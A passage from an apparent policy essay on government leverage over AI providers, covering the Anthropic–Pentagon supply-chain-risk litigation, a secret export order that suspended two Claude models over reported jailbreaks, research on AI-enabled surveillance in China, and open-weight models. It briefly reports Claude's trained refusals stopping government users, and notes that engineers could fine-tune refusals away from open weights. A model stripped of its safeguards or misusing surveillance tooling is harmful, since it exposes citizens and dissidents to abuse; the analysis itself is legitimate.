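Anthropic also had almost no way to enforce its limits. Once it handed the model over to the Pentagon or its main contractor, it could not read the prompts, change the model or shut it down. A monitoring tool gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores. The Pentagon was in much the same position as someone who has downloaded an open-weight model, except that it had promised not to use the model for two purposes.

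With its most powerful customer, Anthropic could rely only on the customer's word and on whatever refusals it had trained into the model. This weakens the argument that a provider's refusals can check the state.

### An ultimatum and two labels

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", then gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If it refused, he would treat it as a danger to the military and label it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work. Or he might treat it as indispensable to the military and use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to make it provide Claude without the limits.

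The government never carried out the second threat, so no court has decided whether it can force a provider to drop its limits. But the government showed that it can punish a provider for keeping them. On February 26 Amodei said publicly that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" on social media and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, with six months for agencies like the Pentagon to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the label and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

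The paperwork came afterwards. On March 3 Hegseth formally labelled Anthropic a risk, relying on a four-page memo that Emil Michael, an under secretary, had written the day before. Anthropic got the notice on March 4. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the contract they were still negotiating and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

Within a week or so, the Treasury, the State Department, the Department of Veterans Affairs and other agencies had cancelled or suspended their use of Claude. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it, and one partner switched to a competitor for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the measures, if they stood, would cost it billions of dollars in 2026.

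The Department of Defense's "supply-chain risk" label usually goes to companies suspected of links to hostile governments (Croxton 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*). Anthropic was the first American company to receive it, according to *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article on the *California Law Review*'s website.

In court the government claimed much less than Hegseth had announced. According to a legal summary, *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the Justice Department told Lin that contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, and could even use it under a general licence to write software for a military system. But Hegseth did not withdraw his post, and law firms were already advising contractors to reconsider their dealings with Anthropic.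 As with the FCC's warnings about drug songs, a threat that went beyond the law changed what companies did before any judge had reviewed it.

### Lin's ruling

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because Hegseth had used two laws, each with its own route for challenges. On March 26, Lin suspended the measures challenged in her court, and on August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech.

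A company claiming retaliation has to show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government then has to show that it would have done the same anyway. Lin relied on several facts about motive:

- The two limits had been in place for two years. In that time the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and customers praised Claude.
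- Nobody in the government had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute reached the press.
- Michael's memo said that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".
- Trump and Hegseth attacked the company's ideology and arrogance in the posts that announced the punishment.

The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused in silence, and that officials who wanted revenge would not have kept negotiating. Lin thought the negotiations instead showed that officials were willing to make a quiet deal once they had made a public example of the company. I think the talks fit either account and the memo is much better evidence, because in it the Pentagon itself gave the company's public statements as a reason.

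The government also retreated from its main technical claim. Michael had written that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The government did not answer Anthropic's evidence that it had no means of doing so, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

Section 3252, passed in 2010, concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin read this as aimed at covert attacks, not an open argument over contract terms. She also found that the Pentagon had failed to explain, as the law requires, why milder measures would not work, and had wrongly denied Anthropic a chance to respond beforehand. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for banning contractors from all business with the company.

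Judge Lin cancelled the supply chain risk label under section 3252 and permanently blocked the government's other measures, but she left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude (Gellis and Masnick, 2026, *supply chain risk*).

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda, gives the best short case against Lin's decision. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that invoking national security can't end judicial review, and that a company may criticise the government or decline its business. He objects that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses. That uncertainty is a good reason for the military to change supplier, but it doesn't explain why the Treasury also had to stop using Claude.

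### The appeals court's ruling

In April, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the label under the other law while the case went on. It weighed a "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against the danger of a court managing the military's AI supply during a war, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a summary of the case. On September 25 the court upheld the label by two votes to one.

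In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the D.C. Circuit's majority opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined. They relied on the refusals that Anthropic trains into Claude, which had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. A recent dispute over an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform when needed. A model that refuses an order in battle could get people killed, even if its maker means no harm. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of AI models shutting down and causing operations to fail.

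Lin had looked at what appear to be the same incidents and found little of substance in them. The best-documented refusals were in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a health agency using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. In the dispute over the operation, an unnamed Anthropic executive had commented to a software supplier, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the blacklisting that the company had no objection.

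On free speech, the majority held that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company favoured more regulation of AI. They also found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to object. In a passage quoted in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), they said that weighing the risks of a new technology was a job for the president and the secretary.

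Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May she had been the one judge to criticise Hegseth's decision openly, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, while Katsas and Rao, both Trump appointees, stressed how unpredictable AI models are. Her disagreement was about whether Anthropic fits the law's definition of a supply chain risk. (The Clearinghouse summary has her arguing that it does, which is almost certainly a slip, since she voted against the majority.)

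### How both rulings can stand

The two courts ruled on different orders under different laws:

| | Section 3252 | The 2018 law |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage or subvert a national security system | Sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" information technology that agencies buy |
| Where a company can challenge it | Ordinary federal courts | Only the appeals court in Washington |
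| Result | Lin cancelled the label | The appeals court upheld it |
| Why the judges thought the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |

"Any person" covers an American company with no hostile intent far more easily than "adversary" does. The second law also lets an agency head delay notice in an urgent case, which helps explain why the courts differed on whether Anthropic should have had a chance to respond first.

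The last row is harder to reconcile because the judges disagree about why the officials acted. The courts reviewed different documents, so neither ruling cancels the other, but those documents came from the same officials in the same week of the same dispute.

For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and out of contractors' work for it, but Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's wider boycott remain blocked. On October 13, Anthropic asked the appeals court's full bench to rehear the case. Its petition argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motives, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words described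 a narrower threat. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that it would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

If the ruling survives, an American provider that insists on limits risks losing its contract, and the government can also stop other companies from using the provider's model in their work for the Pentagon. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors now can't be sure what counts as a supply chain risk.

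### Who took the work

Hegseth had told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, none of which had raised such concerns. Within hours of the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. The two sides said it included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to staff. Amodei was not a neutral judge of a rival's contract, but the January instruction covered every AI contract, so a supplier could hardly have kept the kind of limit Anthropic was defending. The Pentagon's May agreements with eight other companies were for "lawful operational use".

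The military could not replace Claude just by signing contracts, because Claude was built too deeply into classified systems to remove quickly. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* reports that the United States attacked Iran the day after Trump's ban, and that by several accounts Claude was still the main AI tool of the command running the war, inside Palantir's Maven targeting system. For a few months, the government depended on a company it had declared a danger to national security. This did not give Anthropic a say in how the military used Claude, because the military's copies kept working whether or not the company approved.

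### A critic, but not a political opponent

Lin found that the government used its power over a provider to punish criticism, which is one part of entrenchment. At a hearing, the government's lawyer would not answer yes or no when asked whether it would be unconstitutional to end a contract solely to stop public criticism of the president.

The punishment probably affected others too. Trade groups told Lin that their members feared the same treatment, and Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* predicts that contractors will be more careful about discussing disputes with the Pentagon publicly.

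But Anthropic is a supplier that disagreed with the government about AI, not an electoral opponent. Neither court describes an official asking it to change what Claude tells the public, hand over users' conversations, or cut off a politician or journalist. Nor does either opinion cite a plan to use Claude against domestic opponents. The two sides disagreed about whether the company could forbid surveillance in a contract. The government argued that the law already set the limits, while Amodei argued that the law leaves too much room for surveillance.

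The dispute is also evidence that a big provider can resist. Anthropic kept criticising the administration, won an injunction within three weeks of suing, and drew support in court from 149 former judges, retired military officers, and employees of OpenAI and Google. By April the White House was discussing how to work with the company on its new Mythos model. A start-up with one defence contract and a few months' cash might well have signed the clause without the public hearing about it.

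### Three days of Claude Fable 5

On June 12, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department ordered it to suspend access for every foreign national, including those living in the United States. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone.

The government did not publish the order or its reasons. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), Anthropic said that officials were worried about reported jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safety controls. The company replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models had them too. In an account on the blog New Savanna (2026), someone reported the problem to the White House and officials found Anthropic's response unsatisfactory.

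According to Just Security, the legal basis was most likely the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The act lets the department send a company a private letter requiring a licence for anything that might contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Officials regularly send such letters to chip makers about particular customers in China, but they had never used one to cut off nearly everyone in the world from a product. A year earlier, the same administration had dropped the Biden-era export rule on AI as too burdensome for American companies.

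The order did not cover Americans, but they lost access to the models too. Anthropic took the order to require shutting the models down for everyone, presumably because an email address and a payment card don't show a user's nationality. If the woman with the road contract had been using Fable 5 to draft her complaint, she would have lost access on June 12 through no fault of her own. She could have finished the complaint with an older Claude model or another company's chatbot.

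The shutdown was still unresolved after a week. On June 17, according to New Savanna, Anthropic and the administration were negotiating the model's return while leaks to the press made one side or the other look unreasonable. *AI #173*, a newsletter, put the chance that the shutdown would end by July 1 at slightly under 50%. The ban did not keep Anthropic off the market for long, and the company released a successor, Claude Fable 5.2, in November. Officials and executives seem to have bargained over the dispute without involving the models' users.

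The June order is the year's clearest demonstration of government power over an AI provider. Hegseth's label took months to work through the government's systems and produced two lawsuits. The June order was private, gave the public no reasons, and cut off all users of two products at once. It worked so fast because Anthropic held the only copies of the models that the public could reach. If the company had published the weights on June 9, the department could have stopped further downloads from Anthropic but not the use of copies already made.

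Nothing suggests that the order was meant to silence anyone. It cut off the administration's supporters along with its critics, and jailbreaks of a strong model are a legitimate worry. Officials had particular reason to worry about the Mythos line, because Anthropic had introduced an earlier version in April for work on cyber defence, and a model that can find security weaknesses for defenders can also find them for attackers.

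Even so, it was unclear why the department had singled out Anthropic if other models had the same weaknesses. Some observers suspected that the Pentagon dispute had made the company a target. Just Security reports this suspicion without endorsing it, and says the department could settle the matter by publishing what the threat was and what would remove it. Outsiders cannot tell whether a secret order is a security measure or a reprisal. The department also showed that it could already stop a model, with none of the protections against political favouritism that Amodei had asked for earlier that month.

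### Review before release

Executive Order 14409, which Trump issued in June, moves government scrutiny to before a model's public release. A framework for this review followed in August. The government has not published it, and it reportedly exempts American open-weight models.

Review of this kind can protect the public, and Amodei and others had asked for testing before release. It can also give officials power over companies, depending on whether a provider can release a model without approval and how long it has to wait. Open-weight models are only about four months behind the leading ones, so a one-month delay would use up a quarter of a leading provider's advantage over them. An official could therefore hurt a company by responding slowly, without rejecting its model, and the delay would look like ordinary caution.

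For that reason the secrecy matters more than the review itself. If officials reviewed one provider's model in a week and a less friendly provider's in two months, the second company could use a published timetable to prove the unequal treatment. Because the framework is unpublished, neither that company nor the press has a standard to compare its treatment with. This shows a potential for pressure, but not that anyone has used it against providers or for an incumbent's benefit.

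The reported exemption for open-weight models is odd as a safety measure. A developer can't withdraw published weights the way Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, so if checks before release are worthwhile, open-weight models need them more. The exemption makes more sense as industrial policy, since it spares American open models a delay while they compete with Chinese ones.

The exemption would also give American developers some protection from political pressure while it lasts. Officials who disliked an open model could not use the framework to delay its release, but they could remove the exemption before the next release. Developers who wanted to keep the exemption would have a reason not to annoy those officials.

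## Does AI surveillance need a cooperative provider?

Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract partly because it would not let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans. Such a refusal restrains a government only if the government can't do the same work without the provider. Police already use AI other than chatbots to watch people. The best evidence on whether AI helps incumbents is about facial recognition, which matches faces on camera with faces in a database.

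### What Chinese police bought after protests

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied whether unrest led local police in China to buy facial recognition, and whether the purchases then reduced unrest. They identified 9,267 protests, public demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 in a database of news reports, and 28,023 contracts between security agencies and facial recognition companies in the finance ministry's procurement records. In one 2018 contract, a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that would cover at least 30 million people.

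The economists tracked 344 prefectures, the level of government between a province and a county, each quarter. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (about 18 incidents), police bought 0.20 standard deviations more facial recognition in the next quarter, or roughly 0.7 extra contracts compared with an average of 1.7. Purchases were only slightly higher before unrest and jumped in the quarter after it, so police were probably reacting to protests rather than preparing for them.

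A booming city might have both more protests and more money for police software, so the economists used weather the way the 3G study used lightning. Weather affects whether people go out to protest but gives police no obvious reason to buy software. An algorithm searched 18 weather measurements for the combinations that best predicted local unrest, taking into account whether people were protesting elsewhere in China that day. When the economists used only the unrest predicted this way, the estimated rise in purchases was 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations, nearly twice as large as without this method.

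Measuring whether the software works is harder. Police buy more of it where there is more unrest, so a simple comparison could make facial recognition appear to cause protests. The economists therefore looked at how much unrest rose in each prefecture in weather that tends to bring people out. In prefectures with an average stock of police facial recognition, one standard deviation more of such weather raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. Where the stock was one standard deviation larger, the rise was 0.69, a quarter less. Where police had added high-resolution cameras along with the software, the rise was at least halved, but cameras alone made no difference.

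The estimated reduction is a quarter, but the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about a half. Prefectures also chose how much to buy, so heavy and light buyers may differ in ways the economists couldn't measure. They did rule out one likely difference, that calmer places had more modern governments, because facial recognition bought by public bodies other than the police, such as hospitals and schools, did not reduce unrest.

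The study counts reported incidents, so it can't show whether people stayed at home out of fear, police had already arrested the organisers, or the protests moved to places with less surveillance. Beraja and colleagues say they don't attribute China's political stability mainly to AI. Their result is still direct evidence of entrenchment, because fewer protests mean officials face less open criticism.

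A year after buying the software, police departments also hired fewer officers, and a larger share of the new recruits went to desk jobs. Amodei and the researchers who study AI-enabled coups fear that rulers will come to depend on fewer people who could refuse an order, and these hiring changes are a small sign of that shift.

No single supplier could have stopped the police by refusing to sell. The economists counted 7,837 facial recognition companies in China, and 1,095 of them had at least one security contract. Suppliers also had a commercial reason to sell. A company that won its first security contract in a prefecture with recent unrest released about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of 49%, some of them for commercial customers. One likely reason is that police contracts give companies government data, such as street footage, to train their software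 on.

### Selling the systems abroad

Some of these companies also sell abroad. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) lists 1,636 international deals for surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021, collected mostly from company announcements and news reports. Chinese companies made 250 of them and American companies 215. Chinese companies sold to 83 of the hundred largest economies, and American companies to 57.

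Compared with its sales of other advanced technology, China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. American sales showed no such pattern.

The timing of the purchases is further evidence of the buyers' motives. In autocracies and weak democracies, a one-standard-deviation rise in unrest made a country 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI that year. The economists found no such increase in the years before or after, in mature democracies, or in purchases from the United States. Imports of Chinese weapons followed a similar pattern, but Chinese investment in roads and buildings did not.

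Elections became less free and fair in autocracies and weak democracies that bought Chinese AI surveillance systems during unrest. Beraja and colleagues think governments that had decided to tighten control probably both bought the systems and weakened elections, and they don't claim that the systems caused the decline. Countries that bought American systems during unrest saw a similar decline, though that estimate is less certain, so the seller's nationality may matter less than the buyer's intentions.

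Of the 21 autocracies and weak democracies that imported the most surveillance AI during unrest, one became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that imported the least. With so few countries, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about one time in nine.

The export data also provide a rough test of whether companies' refusals limit surveillance. Three of the 23 American companies in the data had published bans on some of these sales. IBM's ban depended on the type of regime, Microsoft's covered police departments, and Google's covered all governments. Microsoft's was the first, in 2018. China's exports already tilted towards autocracies before then, though somewhat less, so the bans didn't create the tilt. Buyers could choose among sellers in 36 countries, so a ban by three companies left them plenty of alternatives.

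### What frightened people don't write

Frightened people change what they write, which makes it harder for software to detect dissent in text. This is less of a problem for facial recognition, because people can't easily change their faces. Yang and Roberts (2023) argue in *The Authoritarian Data Problem* that censorship and propaganda distort the data that AI learns from. A censor's software needs examples of dissent to train on, and the more a government punishes dissent, the fewer examples there are.

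Eddie Yang used 10 million Weibo posts to test how censorship affects the AI that enforces it, according to Farrell (2023) in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*. Yang obtained a model that a Chinese social media company (Farrell doesn't know which) used to score how politically sensitive posts were. Training it on more posts from the censored platform barely improved it. Training it on posts that Chinese speakers had written on Twitter, where Beijing couldn't delete them, made it significantly more accurate. Yang also reports in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* that accuracy fell as repression increased, and fell most during political crises, when a government would most need the software.

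Nathan Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist and former legislator, doubts in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (2026) that foreign data solves the problem. He points out that people inside China use puns, homophones and cultural references that seldom appear on Western platforms. He also reports simulations in which foreign data didn't make up for the bias in domestic data. This is compatible with Yang's result, since foreign data can improve a censor's model a good deal and still leave it worse than one trained on what people in China really think.

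Law also describes how well the system works once censors know what to look for. In September 2025 a live microphone picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150. A WeChat user then sent a colleague a private joke about immortality, and the message never arrived. Software is much worse at recognising a form of protest that nobody has used before, such as the blank sheets of paper that people held up in 2022 to protest against China's COVID-19 rules.

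Even with accurate software, a government must choose between targeting many uninvolved people and missing many organisers. Suppose that 1,000 people in a city of 10 million are planning a protest. If the software flags 90% of them and 1% of everyone else, police get a list of 900 organisers and about 100,000 uninvolved people. If officials raise the threshold so that the software flags 30% of the organisers and 0.01% of everyone else, the list shrinks to about 1,300 people but misses 700 organisers. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026), an article in the *Journal of Democracy*, describes China swinging between the two approaches, tightening control until the number of wrongly targeted people causes a backlash and then abruptly loosening it.

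For these reasons the Chinese system still relies on people. Software screens posts first, and human censors decide the unclear cases. According to PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, the system also relies on neighbourhood committees, local officials and community police stations, and the 2022 protests grew for months despite heavy surveillance. Law cites a Taiwanese estimate that China spent 1.33 trillion yuan on "stability maintenance" in 2019, more than its official military budget of 1.19 trillion. It is unclear whether AI has reduced the cost since then.

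The data problem and the facial recognition study are compatible. Repression gives police more street footage to train AI on, but it leaves little honest opinion on social media. AI may therefore help an autocrat break up a protest without helping much to predict it.

Large language models could lessen the data problem. Yang tested a model built for one company's censors, whereas a model trained on the open web has already learned from a great deal of uncensored argument, some of it in Chinese. Downloading such a model might help a censor about as much as the Twitter posts did, though Yang's experiment doesn't show how large the effect would be for a language model. Yang and Roberts warn that data from democracies can improve the AI that autocracies use for repression in this way.

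### Asking the company for the conversation

People write honestly to chatbots because they believe nobody else will read the conversations, and censors lack this kind of honest text. With a hosted model, the provider has a record of the conversations, and officials can ask for it.

OpenAI publishes how often governments request user data. A request for content, usually under a search warrant, covers what a user typed and what the model answered. A non-content request, usually under a subpoena, covers details such as name, email address and payments. An emergency request concerns a danger of death or serious injury.

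| Requests to OpenAI | July–December 2024 | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 13 | 75 | 146 |
| Non-content | 57 | 224 | 620 |
| Emergency | 1 | 10 | 28 |

These figures come from OpenAI's reports for 2024 and 2025 and its *Trust & transparency* page. Content and non-content requests both grew about elevenfold in 18 months. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data for 62 of the 75 content requests, 146 of the 224 non-content requests and one of the ten emergency requests. The content it disclosed came from 84 accounts.

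Anthropic receives far fewer requests. It reported no content, non-content or emergency requests in the first half of 2025. In the second half, it received two content requests and complied with both, and it provided data in response to seven of 20 non-content requests. Officials also asked it seven times to preserve records. The company asks agencies to go to the customer directly where possible.

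So far these numbers reflect investigations of particular people. Even 146 requests in six months is very few for a service with hundreds of millions of users. A government would need a different kind of access to read its citizens' conversations in bulk. But the totals exclude secret national security orders, which US law lets companies report only as a range. OpenAI's range for the second half of 2025 was 0 to 249.

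The totals also don't distinguish murder inquiries from investigations of politicians' critics, so they can't show whether incumbents have used these powers for political ends. An incumbent could expose a journalist with a single warrant, which wouldn't stand out among hundreds of others.

The main safeguard is the law in the place the request comes from. Under a policy in force since January 1, 2026, OpenAI discloses user data only in an emergency or in response to valid legal process that meets international human rights standards (OpenAI 2026). The company could use that condition to refuse an autocrat's court order. The condition gives users less protection where the courts are respected but the law is broad.

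Companies and other opponents in civil lawsuits can seek chatbot records, as well as officials, according to a *Washington Post* report excerpted in Slashdot's *Chatbot Conversations Can Become Evidence in Court* (2026). The report calls chatbots "custodians of a fast-growing trove of intimate data". Conversations with a chatbot also lack the legal privilege that protects what a client tells a lawyer, according to IBTimes UK's *Private ChatGPT Conversations Are Increasingly Turning Up as Evidence in US Court* (2026). If the woman with the road contract published her accusation, the mayor might be able to get her drafts without the police, by suing her for defamation and asking the court for them.

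### When the government already has the data

A government that analyses data it already holds, such as call records and camera footage, needs a provider only if it chooses a hosted model.

Reading the 10 million posts in Yang's test would cost around $130 with an open model and $700 with a closed one, assuming about 100 tokens per short post and the average prices US businesses pay. Neither cost is an obstacle, so a provider can limit this kind of surveillance only by refusing to do it.

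Anthropic (2026) reports banning 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. That total covers every breach of its rules, including use from countries it doesn't serve, so it is weak evidence about surveillance. Users appealed 398,000 of the bans, and the company reversed 42,000 of them. A company that bans this many accounts will sometimes cut off someone who has done nothing wrong, and that person's only immediate recourse is to appeal to the company.

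In February 2025, OpenAI reported banning accounts, apparently run from China, whose users had asked ChatGPT to help debug code for a tool that monitored posts on X, Facebook and other Western platforms. The users claimed that the tool sent reports to Chinese authorities. In October, OpenAI described a user who wanted help writing a proposal for a system that would compare Uyghurs' travel bookings with police records. Semafor reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had declined requests from contractors working with U.S. federal law enforcement because of its rules on surveillance.

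In the February case, the monitoring tool appeared to run on Meta's Llama. OpenAI could ban the programmers from using ChatGPT to fix their code, but neither OpenAI nor Meta could switch off the model inside the tool.

Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to China's People's Liberation Army had also adapted a Llama model into ChatBIT, a tool for gathering and processing military intelligence. A separate Chinese paper described using Llama for "intelligence policing", in which a model goes through large amounts of data to help police make decisions. Meta's licence prohibited military use, and the company called the army's use unauthorised, but it had no technical means of stopping it.

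Chinese agencies now have strong open models made in China. In October 2025, Reuters reported finding a dozen tenders issued that year by Chinese military bodies that mentioned DeepSeek, and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. Tenders show what a military wants to buy, and research papers may describe systems that were never deployed, so neither is evidence that the systems work. But they do show officials planning to use models that the developers can't withdraw.

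The US government has the same option. Days after the ChatBIT report, Meta opened Llama to American defence agencies and their contractors, and in 2025 the agency that handles federal purchasing approved it for use across the government. Jared Grogan argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that open weights give a state more control than a contract does, because a government that holds the weights doesn't depend on a vendor's policies, finances or staff.

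The Pentagon dispute supports Grogan on one point. If the military had used an open-weight model, its own engineers could have fine-tuned away the kind of refusals that worried the appeals court. Michael and Hegseth would have had no supplier to argue with, and the public would probably not have heard about the surveillance clause.

### Who gains from a downloaded model

Open weights hinder a government most when it wants to read private conversations with AI, because officials have no company to send a warrant to when the model runs on the user's own computer. The protection is strongest for people who expect to be targets and set this up in advance, and weak for the general public, since few people may go to that trouble.

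Open weights help the government analyse bulk data without refusals, account bans or the risk of a public dispute with the provider. But one American company's decision to withhold its weights makes little difference as long as strong Chinese models are free to download.

Whether language models are open or hosted hardly matters for facial recognition, because police buy specialised software for it. More than a thousand Chinese companies have sold them this software, so no small group of providers could prevent this kind of surveillance by refusing to sell. Limits on it have to come from rules on what police may collect and buy.

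Citizens can also use AI to scrutinize officials. The woman with the complaint about her mayor could use a model on her laptop to search all her town's road contracts for those that went to the same few companies. A hosted model could do this too, but with a local one, no provider would have a record of what she was looking for. Either way, she depends on the town publishing its contracts, just as Beraja and colleagues depended on the finance ministry's database of nearly three million contracts to trace police spending across China. The police, however, can read her posts without her permission.

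## Do open weights put AI beyond a government's reach?

Even when someone wants to run a model on her own laptop, a government can try to stop her from getting the model or the hardware it needs. It may not need to if the developer has already trained the model to avoid subjects the government considers sensitive. The government can also stop developers from publishing new models.

### Getting a copy

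In January 2025 Italy's data-protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' personal data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores. South Korea suspended new downloads of the app the following month. Both measures applied to DeepSeek's own service, but the weights of its R1 model stayed on Hugging Face, where the American search company Perplexity published a retrained copy that February.

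The regulators objected to where users' data went, and that problem doesn't arise when the model runs on a server its developer doesn't control. Airbnb defends its use of Chinese models the same way, saying it runs them only through approved providers in the United States, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne.

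Italy and South Korea weren't trying to keep AI from their critics. A government with that aim would probably start with the download sites. China blocked Hugging Face in 2023, and developers there turned to mirror copies and to ModelScope, a similar site that Alibaba runs. Open models remained available in China, but the block moved much of the downloading to a company that answers to the Chinese government.

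In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Jensen Huang (2026) said on September 3 that Nvidia "has agreed to acquire" Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion. Gladstein, who credits Huang with leading the acquisition, writes as though it were already complete. Huang promises that the site, which now has more than 3 million models, will keep carrying models from every developer and that nobody will need Nvidia's chips to use it.

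Those promises bind Nvidia, not the US government. In June the government cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models with an order it never published. A single order to remove a model from Hugging Face would make it harder to find in every country, though people who already had it could pass it on.

### Memory and money

A model needs memory roughly equal to its number of weights times the size of each weight. Developers often publish weights at 16 bits, or two bytes, each. At that size, R1's 671 billion weights take up about 1,340 gigabytes (GB), and the conversation needs working memory on top of that. People can shrink a model by rounding each weight to fewer bits, which is called quantization, but this usually makes the model somewhat worse.

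| Model | Weights | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits | At 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max | 2.4 trillion | 4,800 GB | 2,400 GB | 1,200 GB | 600 GB |
| DeepSeek's R1 | 671 billion | 1,342 GB | 671 GB | 336 GB | 168 GB |
| Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Bolt | 74 billion | 148 GB | 74 GB | 37 GB | 19 GB |
| A phone-sized model | 6 billion | 12 GB | 6 GB | 3 GB | 1.5 GB |

Suppose a data-centre chip with 192 GB of memory costs $40,000. Running Qwen3.8-Max at 8 bits takes thirteen of these chips. They usually come eight to a server, so the buyer needs two servers, and the chips alone cost $640,000. At 16 bits the chips cost about $1.3 million. Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy, estimates that the hardware to run the most capable open models at full capacity costs millions of dollars (Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*). A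 ministry or a large newspaper group could pay that, but hardly any private person could.

People can run smaller models on hardware they can buy. Ko (2026), in *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, ran Bolt and a smaller Qwen model on a single graphics card with 32 GB of memory, a type that launched at about $2,000 in 2025. A phone has much less memory to spare. *Outcry*, a technical description of a chatbot for activists, reports that the chatbot uses about 3 GB on a four-year-old phone. At 4 bits per weight, 3 GB holds 6 billion weights, one four-hundredth as many as Qwen3.8-Max has. That is too few for the assistants Gladstein wants activists to have.

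Running an open-weight model isn't easy, even with the right hardware. The computer scientist Colin Raffel points out that a user has to work out which models fit the hardware, which compressed version to take and which program to run it with, whereas a hosted chatbot needs only a login (Raffel, in *Small personalized language models*). Similar inconvenience kept most Chinese internet users from bothering with a VPN.

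People who want to use the biggest open models therefore have to rent access or share a server. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a count in which only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offer the chips that AI needs. China and the United States together have 49 regions with such chips, and the rest of the world has 52. A campaigner in a country without one usually has to send her questions abroad if she rents a model. This may protect her from her own government, but she then depends on a foreign company and a working internet connection. A campaign group could instead buy one server for all its members, who would have to trust whoever looks after it.

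Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, opposes restricting open weights and would put the safeguards in the chips instead. Chips could record what they run and limit large jobs that nobody has vouched for. If governments adopted this, anyone could still download a model, but whoever controlled the chips would decide who could use it at scale. Gomes lists civil liberties as an unsolved problem, along with the many older chips that lack these features. Dissidents could keep using those older chips.

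### What the developer left in the weights

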